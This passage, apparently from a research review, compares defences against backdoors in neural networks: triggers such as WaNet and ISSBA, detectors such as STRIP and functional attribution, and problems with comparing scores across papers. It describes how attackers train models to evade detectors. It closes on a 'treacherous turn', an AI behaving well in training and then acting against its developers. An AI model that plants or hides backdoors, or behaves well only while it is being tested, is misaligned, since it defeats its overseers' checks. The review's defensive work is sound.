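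An attacker who controls training can also adapt it to these detectors. Liu and colleagues added a term to the training objective that makes clean and triggered images respond alike to corruption. In one CIFAR-10 test, this cut TeCo's AUROC on ISSBA from 0.868 to 0.591, while the attack's ASR fell only from 97.2% to 91.7% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 89.8%. The same method reduced BadNets' ASR far more, and it failed to hide ISSBA on traffic signs and CIFAR-100, where TeCo's AUROC stayed above 0.91. Hou and colleagues trained models to classify clean images correctly even after amplification. IBD-PSC's lowest AUROC was then 0.819 for WaNet, compared with 0.986 for BadNets.

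*BaDExpert* fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few clean images with deliberately wrong labels, so that the copy forgets the ordinary task but keeps the backdoor. If the copy and the original then agree on an input, the backdoor probably produced the label. The method assumes nothing about the trigger's size or shape, but it does assume that the backdoor still works after the copy has forgotten the ordinary task. All-to-all backdoors may not, because they also need the model to recognise the true class.

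### Scoring repairs and detectors together

BackdoorBench's DER, which weighs the fall in ASR against the fall in clean accuracy, makes it possible to compare a repaired model with a run-time detector. Suppose a model has an ASR of 95% and clean accuracy of 93%, and a detector rejects 90% of triggered inputs and 5% of clean ones. Keenan and colleagues count a rejected clean input as an error. If the detector rejects correctly and incorrectly classified images equally often, ASR falls to 0.10 × 95% = 9.5% and clean accuracy to 0.95 × 93% = 88.35%. Then

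DER = (0.855 − 0.0465 + 1) / 2 ≈ 0.90

With the best possible threshold, no detector scores below 0.5, the DER for doing nothing. The highest possible score is (ASR + 1) / 2, or 0.975 in this example, so even a perfect detector gets a lower DER on a weaker backdoor.

### Comparing how losses move

Keenan and colleagues' own detector, functional attribution, compares an input with trusted inputs without using their activations. The idea is that if two inputs depend on the same mechanism in the network, small changes to the weights should raise and lower their losses together. For images, the method works as follows:

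1. Start from the trained weights and take 2,000 small random steps. Each step also pulls the weights back towards their original values and towards a low loss on a separate set of clean images.
2. After each step, record the loss on every trusted and test input. For each input, treat the label that the unaltered model predicted as the correct one, so that the loss measures how firmly the model keeps its original answer.
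3. Discard the first 250 steps, which leaves a series of 1,750 losses for each input.
4. Correlate the test input's series with that of each trusted input, average the correlations within each class, and take the highest class average.

In symbols, the class-clustered score is

S(x) = max over classes c of [average of corr(ℓₓ, ℓ_z) over trusted inputs z in class c]

where ℓₓ and ℓ_z are the two series of losses. A low score is suspicious, because it means that the input's losses do not move with those of any trusted class.

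For example, suppose a trusted airplane image has losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 at four steps. Another clean airplane image, with losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, has a correlation of 1 with the trusted one. A triggered frog image, with losses of 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, has a correlation of 0 with it, even though the unaltered model labels all three images "airplane".

### The argument about flat directions

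Keenan and colleagues explain the method by the shape of the loss around the trained weights. Some changes to the weights sharply raise the loss on trusted inputs, while others hardly affect it. These are called sharp and flat directions. In a simplified model, the covariance between the losses of two inputs is approximately

Cov(ℓ, ℓ') ≈ Σᵢ gᵢg'ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ)

Here gᵢ and g'ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in direction i, and λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. β controls how strongly the random steps avoid raising the clean loss, and γ controls how close they stay to the original weights. The steps go further in flat directions, so those directions get more weight in the sum.

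The loss on clean inputs slopes mostly in sharp directions, where small changes disrupt ordinary predictions. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor must lie mainly in flat directions, because changes in sharp ones would have damaged clean accuracy and exposed it. If so, the slopes for clean and triggered inputs rarely coincide, and their losses change almost independently.

A two-direction example shows why the method uses correlation instead of covariance. Give the sharp direction a weight of 0.1 and the flat one a weight of 1:

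| Input | Slope in sharp direction | Slope in flat direction | Covariance with trusted input | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 3 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Clean | 2 | 0.1 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Triggered | 0.2 | 3 | 0.66 | 0.23 |

The triggered input has slightly more covariance with the trusted one, but only because its own loss varies so much. Correlation removes that effect.

Keenan and colleagues tested the argument on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate all the curvatures. They trained it on shrunken MNIST digits, then added a backdoor triggered by noise blended in at 20% opacity. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared slope for clean images, while triggered images needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. This supports the claim that the backdoor lies mostly in flat directions, at least for a blend added after ordinary training.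 When an attacker only supplies data, the victim's network usually learns both tasks together instead.

The margin was small, however. Their theory predicts detection when a certain combination of overlap and variability exceeds 1, and in this network it was 1.15. The derivation also assumes that the trained weights lie at the minimum of a simple, bowl-shaped loss surface. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that real networks do not meet this assumption and offer the theory as intuition.

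By the same argument, a backdoor should be harder to detect when its slopes overlap more with those of the ordinary task, because it should produce a higher correlation with trusted inputs. In the gradient measurements described earlier, WaNet and ISSBA overlapped with the ordinary task more than Blended did, so they should be harder to detect.

### Results on BackdoorBench

Keenan and colleagues report an average DER of 0.93 across four data sets and seven attacks, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next-best defence. The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%, with each run-time detector at its best-case threshold. TrojanNN uses a local trigger that the attacker optimises to activate chosen neurons strongly.

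| Defence | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.791 | 0.937 | 0.500 | 0.975 |
| TeCo | 0.558 | 0.677 | 0.500 | 0.811 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.500 | 0.959 | 0.500 | 0.519 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.910 | 0.943 | 0.902 | 0.913 |
| Functional attribution, class-clustered | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.994 |
| Functional attribution, offline | 0.995 | 0.965 | 0.907 | 0.998 |

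Functional attribution detected the local trigger and the blended trigger almost equally well. Its class-clustered version scored lower on WaNet and ISSBA. This fits the argument about overlap, but a lower attack success rate for these attacks could also reduce the scores. Three older defences did better than the class-clustered version on ISSBA.

The offline version examines all the test inputs together. It uses UMAP, which places similar items close together on a map, and measures each input's distance from the ten nearest trusted inputs. Triggered inputs share a mechanism, so their losses tend to move together and they form their own group on the map. The offline version therefore still looks for a cluster, but in how losses move rather than in activations. It can't check a single input as it arrives, and it did not help with WaNet on CIFAR-10.

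TeCo's scores are far lower than its AUROC would suggest, especially for WaNet. Part of the reason may be that Keenan and colleagues used only five of the 15 kinds of corruption. STRIP's DER of 0.937 on ISSBA is harder to explain, because its earlier AUROC of 0.364 is too low to allow such a high DER at any threshold. The two tests used the same network design and BackdoorBench's version of the attack, but different poisoning rates. STRIP also scored at least 0.93 against ISSBA on the other three data sets, so one unusual model can't explain the conflict.

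STRIP's results on WaNet are more consistent. The detector scored 0.500 on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, 0.599 on CIFAR-100 and 0.711 on Tiny-ImageNet. These scores agree with Nguyen and Tran's finding that STRIP's overlays destroy the warp.

Neural Cleanse's results depend heavily on the data set:

| Data set | Blended | ISSBA | WaNet | TrojanNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.500 | 0.959 | 0.500 | 0.519 |
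| CIFAR-100 | 0.970 | 0.934 | 0.944 | 0.494 |
| GTSRB | 0.973 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.914 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.496 | 0.964 | 0.971 | 0.985 |

Most scores are either close to 0.5 or above 0.9. A score of exactly 0.500 suggests that Neural Cleanse flagged nothing and left the model unchanged. WaNet evaded Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB but not on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet. Of these four datasets, Nguyen and Tran had tested only the first two.

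ISSBA is the only one of these four attacks that Neural Cleanse handled well on every data set, although the original paper presents the attack as resistant to this defence. The most likely reason is that ISSBA's noise contains a shared pattern. A single reconstructed trigger can imitate this pattern, and ISSBA has no equivalent of noise mode to stop the network from using it. The original tests also used much larger images, which may have made the search for a trigger harder. Neural Cleanse fine-tunes the model after flagging it, so a high DER does not prove that the defence reconstructed the right trigger.

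Neural Cleanse's failures on TrojanNN show that a local trigger does not guarantee success. An optimised patch may produce a mask no smaller than those of the other classes, but the scores alone can't confirm this. Neural Cleanse's results vary between runs, so a single failure may be chance, but its four successes out of four on ISSBA are less likely to be.

Functional attribution also performs unevenly across datasets. On traffic signs, the class-clustered score reached only 0.704 on Blended and 0.747 on ISSBA, while a plain average over all trusted inputs reached 0.996 and 0.994. On CIFAR-100, the class-clustered version was better on all six attacks. The online average of 0.93 comes from a third version, which also penalises differences in the size of the losses. A defender would have to choose among these versions without knowing which suits the model.

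### Less poison, other anomalies and cost

All the methods do worse when the attacker poisons fewer images. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 images on CIFAR-10, the offline version of functional attribution averaged 0.70 across the four data sets, the best online version 0.63, and the best other defence 0.59. Some of this drop may come from weaker backdoors rather than missed triggers, since even a perfect detector would score only 0.70 if the ASR were 40%.

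Functional attribution needs relatively few trusted images. On a Blended CIFAR-10 model, the class-clustered version had an AUROC of 0.988 with 50. It is more sensitive to contamination of the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878. Trusted images that carried WaNet's warp instead had almost no effect.

Keenan and colleagues also tested anomalies other than triggers, which matter for mechanistic anomaly detection. They ran four kinds of input through a backdoored CIFAR-10 model: clean images, triggered images, adversarial images with small changes designed to cause errors, and photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the model's classes. The four kinds formed separate groups on a map of the correlations between losses. However, existing methods did better on a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images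 when those images resembled the training data.

Functional attribution does not use activations, so it may also catch backdoors that an attacker has trained to produce normal-looking activations. Keenan and colleagues tested this on a language model trained with a penalty on differences between clean and triggered activations. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.910 for the best of four activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues did not train a model to evade functional attribution, so they did not test how well it would resist an attacker who knew about it.

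Functional attribution is slow because it runs every input through many slightly different versions of the model. On an H100 graphics processor, it took 120 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for STRIP and 64 for TeCo. Reducing the number of steps from 2,000 to 250 cut the time to about 15 milliseconds, with little loss of accuracy on the one attack tested. Activation-based detectors typically need only one pass through the model per image. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a fast detector with a low threshold first, and running functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. This saves time, but any triggered input that the first detector misses never reaches the second.

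## Can detection rates from different papers be compared?

Detection rates from different papers are hard to compare, even for attacks with the same name on the same data set. The trigger, the amount of poisoned data, the network and the scoring often differ, and any of these can affect the detection rate more than whether the trigger is a patch or covers the whole image.

### Different triggers under one name

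Qi and colleagues use "Blended" for a Hello Kitty picture over the whole image at 20% opacity. *Invisible Backdoor Attack With Sample Specific Triggers* uses the same name for a small white square at 10% opacity in the corner of a 224 by 224 image. The square's PSNR of 45.8 dB corresponds to an L2 norm of about 2. A full-image blend like the one in the earlier worked example would have an L2 norm of about 27 at that size. Because the square is a faint patch, ISSBA's better results against defences in that paper are not evidence that ISSBA is harder to detect than a full-image blend.

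Conversely, *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023), a study of poisoned image generators, uses the name "BadNets-2" for a trigger that is almost Qi and colleagues' blend. The attack multiplies a Hello Kitty pattern by 0.2 and adds it to the image, but doesn't dim the original picture.

The trigger can even change within one paper. Qi and colleagues found both Hello Kitty and the BadNets patch too weak to plant a backdoor on the larger Imagenette photographs, so they replaced Hello Kitty with random noise and the patch with a Firefox logo.

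WaNet varies even more. Nguyen and Tran assumed an attacker who controls training. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), Huang, Li and colleagues point out that WaNet changes only the training data, not the loss, schedule or network, so they reimplemented it as data poisoning. In one setting they kept the original 4 by 4 grid, strength of 0.5 and 20% share of noise-mode images.

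The two versions still differ because Nguyen and Tran's program picks new images to warp in every pass through the data. With a 10% chance each time, only about one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images would never be warped in 100 passes. An attacker who only supplies data must choose 5,000 images in advance, so the network sees the warp on fewer images.

Limiting WaNet to data poisoning seems to weaken the attack only a little when many images are poisoned. Hou and colleagues used a data-only WaNet with 10% poisoned images and another 20% that kept their true labels, as in noise mode. On CIFAR-10, its attack success rate (ASR) was 97.8% with all-to-one labels and 87.9% with all-to-all labels, compared with 99.6% and 93.4% in the original paper.

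*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) still uses noise mode, which warps another 20% of the training images in addition to the poisoned ones but keeps their correct labels. At a poisoning rate of 50%, this leaves only 30% of the training images unaltered. Clean accuracy starts to drop once the poisoning rate passes 30%.

On ImageNet, however, Huang and colleagues found that noise mode greatly weakened the attack, so they left it out. They also used a grid of 224 by 224 control points and a strength of 1. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* likewise sets the grid to the size of the image and the strength to 1.

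These settings produce a fixed pattern of jitter rather than a smooth warp, because with one control point per pixel there is nothing to interpolate and neighbouring pixels move independently. Under the original code's scaling, each pixel moves about half a pixel horizontally and half a pixel vertically. The pattern resembles the jitter that noise mode trains a network to ignore, which may be why noise mode interfered with the attack. Because the two triggers differ in kind, a detector's success on this version is weak evidence about the original WaNet.

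### How much poison?

The poisoning rate is 0.3% in most of Qi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, 5% in the main results of Keenan and colleagues, and 10% in the original WaNet and ISSBA papers. The effect on the target class also depends on the number of classes. The table assumes all-to-one labels and poisoned images taken from classes other than the target.

| Data set | Clean images per class | Poisoned share of target class at 0.3% | At 5% | At 10% |
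|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 3% | 33% | 50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 23% | 83% | 91% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 500 | 38% | 91% | 95% |

Filters that look for a small group of outliers work best towards the left of the table, because towards the right the genuine images are the small group. The amount of poison also changes how easily Spectral Signatures can detect a given gap between the groups. For the same gap, the poison adds about eight times as much variance at 5% on CIFAR-10 as at 0.3%. A method could therefore look much better in one paper than in another even if the trigger separated the images equally well in both.

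A higher poisoning rate usually also makes the network learn the backdoor more reliably, which raises ASR and may widen the gap itself. At low rates, results depend more on chance. When Wu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which images to poison, the choice clearly affected ASR at a rate of 1%, but most methods gave similar results at 10%.

Papers also define "poisoning rate" differently. *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* defines it as a share of the images outside the target class, so a 10% rate on CIFAR-10 would be 4,500 images instead of 5,000. For attacks that leave labels unchanged, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* defines it as a share of the target class alone. The 50% it lists for SIG would be only 5% of a data set with ten equal classes.

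### Image size and network

A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 one. A blend that changes each value by the same amount at both sizes therefore has an L2 norm seven times larger on the larger image. A 3 by 3 patch has the same L2 norm at both sizes but covers a much smaller part of the larger image. WaNet's warp is relatively weaker on the larger image. These three attacks may therefore rank differently at the two sizes.

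The choice of network can affect the detection rate even more. Qi and colleagues tested Spectral Signatures against their two adaptive attacks on three network designs. The table shows the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that the filter removed.

| Network | Numbers in the latent representation | Adaptive blend | Adaptive patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 64 | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 59.3% | 53.3% |
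| MobileNet-V2 | 1,280 | 3.3% | 2.7% |

Switching from MobileNet-V2 to VGG-16 raised the detection rate for the blend by 56 percentage points, while switching between the blend and the patches never changed the rate by more than six. Differences in attack strength can't explain the increase for the blend, because its ASR was between 72% and 77% on all three networks.

Wu and colleagues found that the network also affects how well each attack works. WaNet and ISSBA generally had a lower ASR on VGG19-BN than on networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input directly to a later layer. BadNets was especially effective on VGG19-BN. Testing only on VGG19-BN could make spread triggers look harder to detect because the model learned them less well.

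### What each score measures

Elimination rates, AUROC and DER measure different things. An elimination rate describes a filter's performance at one threshold, and it means little without the share of clean images the filter removes at that threshold. A run-time detector's DER also depends on one threshold, while AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds.

Two very different detectors can have the same AUROC and nearly the same DER. Suppose a model has an ASR of 95% and clean accuracy of 93%. Detector A scores 80% of triggered inputs above every clean input, but can't distinguish the other 20% from clean ones. Detector B scores 80% of clean inputs below every triggered input, but can't distinguish the other 20% from triggered ones.

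| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| DER at the best threshold | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Triggered inputs caught with 1% false alarms | 80% | 5% |
| DER with 5% false alarms | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Detector B reaches its best DER only when it rejects a fifth of all clean inputs, so it would be almost useless to a user who can tolerate few false alarms.

The example also shows why Keenan and colleagues' DER figures are a best case. They use the best threshold for each run-time detector, and finding that threshold requires knowing which test inputs carry the trigger. For a real defender, who wouldn't know this, Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to allow a fixed rate of false alarms on the trusted set, such as 5%, or adjusting it to the scores seen in use.

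The comparison with STRIP and TeCo is fair in this respect, because all three methods got the same advantage. The comparison with repair methods such as Neural Cleanse and Adversarial Neuron Pruning is less even, because the figures for those methods come from BackdoorBench's public leaderboard, which uses each method's default settings.

Converting one metric into another can expose conflicts between papers. When Hou and colleagues used SCALE-UP to filter CIFAR-10 training data, it flagged 98.5% of blended images and 25.8% of clean ones. Every flagged image has a higher score than every unflagged one, so the AUROC must be at least 0.985 × (1 − 0.258) ≈ 0.73. The *IBD-PSC* paper reported an AUROC of only 0.644 for SCALE-UP on blended CIFAR-10 images. One possible reason for the difference is that a filter examines images the network has trained on, while a run-time detector examines new ones.

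ASR after a defence also needs a baseline from a model trained without poison. Hou and colleagues tested a Blended attack with random false labels, and ASR was still 63.6% after their filter had removed 99.4% of the poison. A model trained without any poison had an ASR of 69.6% on the same test, so the 63.6% is not evidence that the filter failed. The blend alone seems to make many pictures hard to recognise.

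### Problems in the shared data

BackdoorBench should solve many of these problems, because it gives everyone the same poisoned images and trained models. But Keenan and colleagues found errors and gaps in its published data:

- On Tiny-ImageNet, the listed clean accuracy and ASR for BadNets, Blended and ISSBA are identical at poisoning rates of 0.1% and 1%. Ten times as much poison is very unlikely to give exactly the same results, so Keenan and colleagues conclude that someone entered the data incorrectly.
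- They could not recreate all the triggered images for the input-aware attack and for a clean-label attack, because the download lacks files needed for the final processing step.
- They could not reproduce the listed ASR for BadNets.

The main results for functional attribution leave out the affected combinations, covering 25 of the 28 possible pairings of seven attacks with four data sets. BadNets is not among the seven, and the only local trigger left is TrojanNN's optimised one. The results therefore can't show whether functional attribution detects spread triggers as well as it detects an ordinary fixed patch.

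The BadNets problem also weakens the leaderboard's support for Wu and colleagues' finding that most defences do well against BadNets and badly against Blended. The general pattern probably holds, because Qi and colleagues trained their own models and also found the BadNets patch easier to detect.

Keenan and colleagues tested one downloaded model for each pairing, while Qi and colleagues averaged three training runs. WaNet's attack success rate can vary widely between runs, so a single downloaded model may not be typical.

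### What a high score shows about mechanistic anomaly detection

Even a fair comparison would not show whether methods that detect backdoors also detect the failures that motivate mechanistic anomaly detection. Jenner and colleagues see a useful similarity between a backdoor and a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well during training and then acts against its developers once it can succeed. In both cases, the model behaves normally on almost everything its developers test, until a rare situation sets off different behaviour.

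Backdoors also let researchers measure progress, with existing defences as baselines for new methods. This is a good reason to use backdoors to rule out weak detectors. A method that can't distinguish a planted mechanism from ordinary classification is unlikely to recognise a subtler mechanism.

Success against backdoors is a weaker argument for trusting a detector, because a backdoored model has been trained throughout to behave badly. Jenner and colleagues' main worry about a scheming model is that it would behave badly "zero-shot", without having been trained to do so. This difference affects which defences make sense. Fine-tuning on trusted data works fairly well against backdoors, but against a treacherous turn it would only be more of the normal training the model had already been through.

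The same difference could affect functional attribution, whose theory places backdoors mainly in flat directions. An AI that acted badly without practice might rely on the same knowledge and planning it uses in ordinary work, so its losses could move together with those of trusted inputs. Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be a better test here, since nobody trains the model to fail on them. Keenan and colleagues' map separated adversarial images from clean ones, but they present this as preliminary evidence.

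It is also hard to tell whether an image backdoor detector has found an unusual mechanism or just an unusual picture. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector caught most blended images without using the backdoored model. WaNet's noise-mode images would be a useful control because they contain the warp but the model usually classifies them correctly. A detector that flagged them as often as triggered images would probably be responding to the distortion rather than the backdoor.

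Scoring by input creates a related problem. Suppose a trigger works on 89% of images, and the model processes the other 11% normally. A perfect mechanistic detector would treat that 11% as normal, but if every triggered image counts as an anomaly, its AUROC would be only 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.5 ≈ 0.95. Keenan and colleagues avoid this in their language-model tests by scoring only triggered inputs that activate the backdoor and clean inputs that get a normal response.

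The benchmark tests are also easier than real use because Keenan and colleagues take the trusted images and the clean test images from the same data set, so normal inputs always resemble the trusted ones. In practice, harmless inputs change over time, and a detector would have to distinguish new but normal behaviour from anomalies. Jenner and colleagues list this kind of shift among the factors that may make the task harder.

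They also warn that researchers may end up optimising for the benchmark instead of the real problem, and that it may be hard to tell whether a benchmark is a good substitute for that problem. They propose using many benchmarks of different difficulties and deliberately attacking the detectors. Adding blends, warps and sample-specific noise to a set of patch triggers makes the inputs more varied, but in every case someone has still trained the model to misbehave. As an alternative, Jenner and colleagues propose testing whether detectors can distinguish between mechanisms that a model developed in ordinary training.
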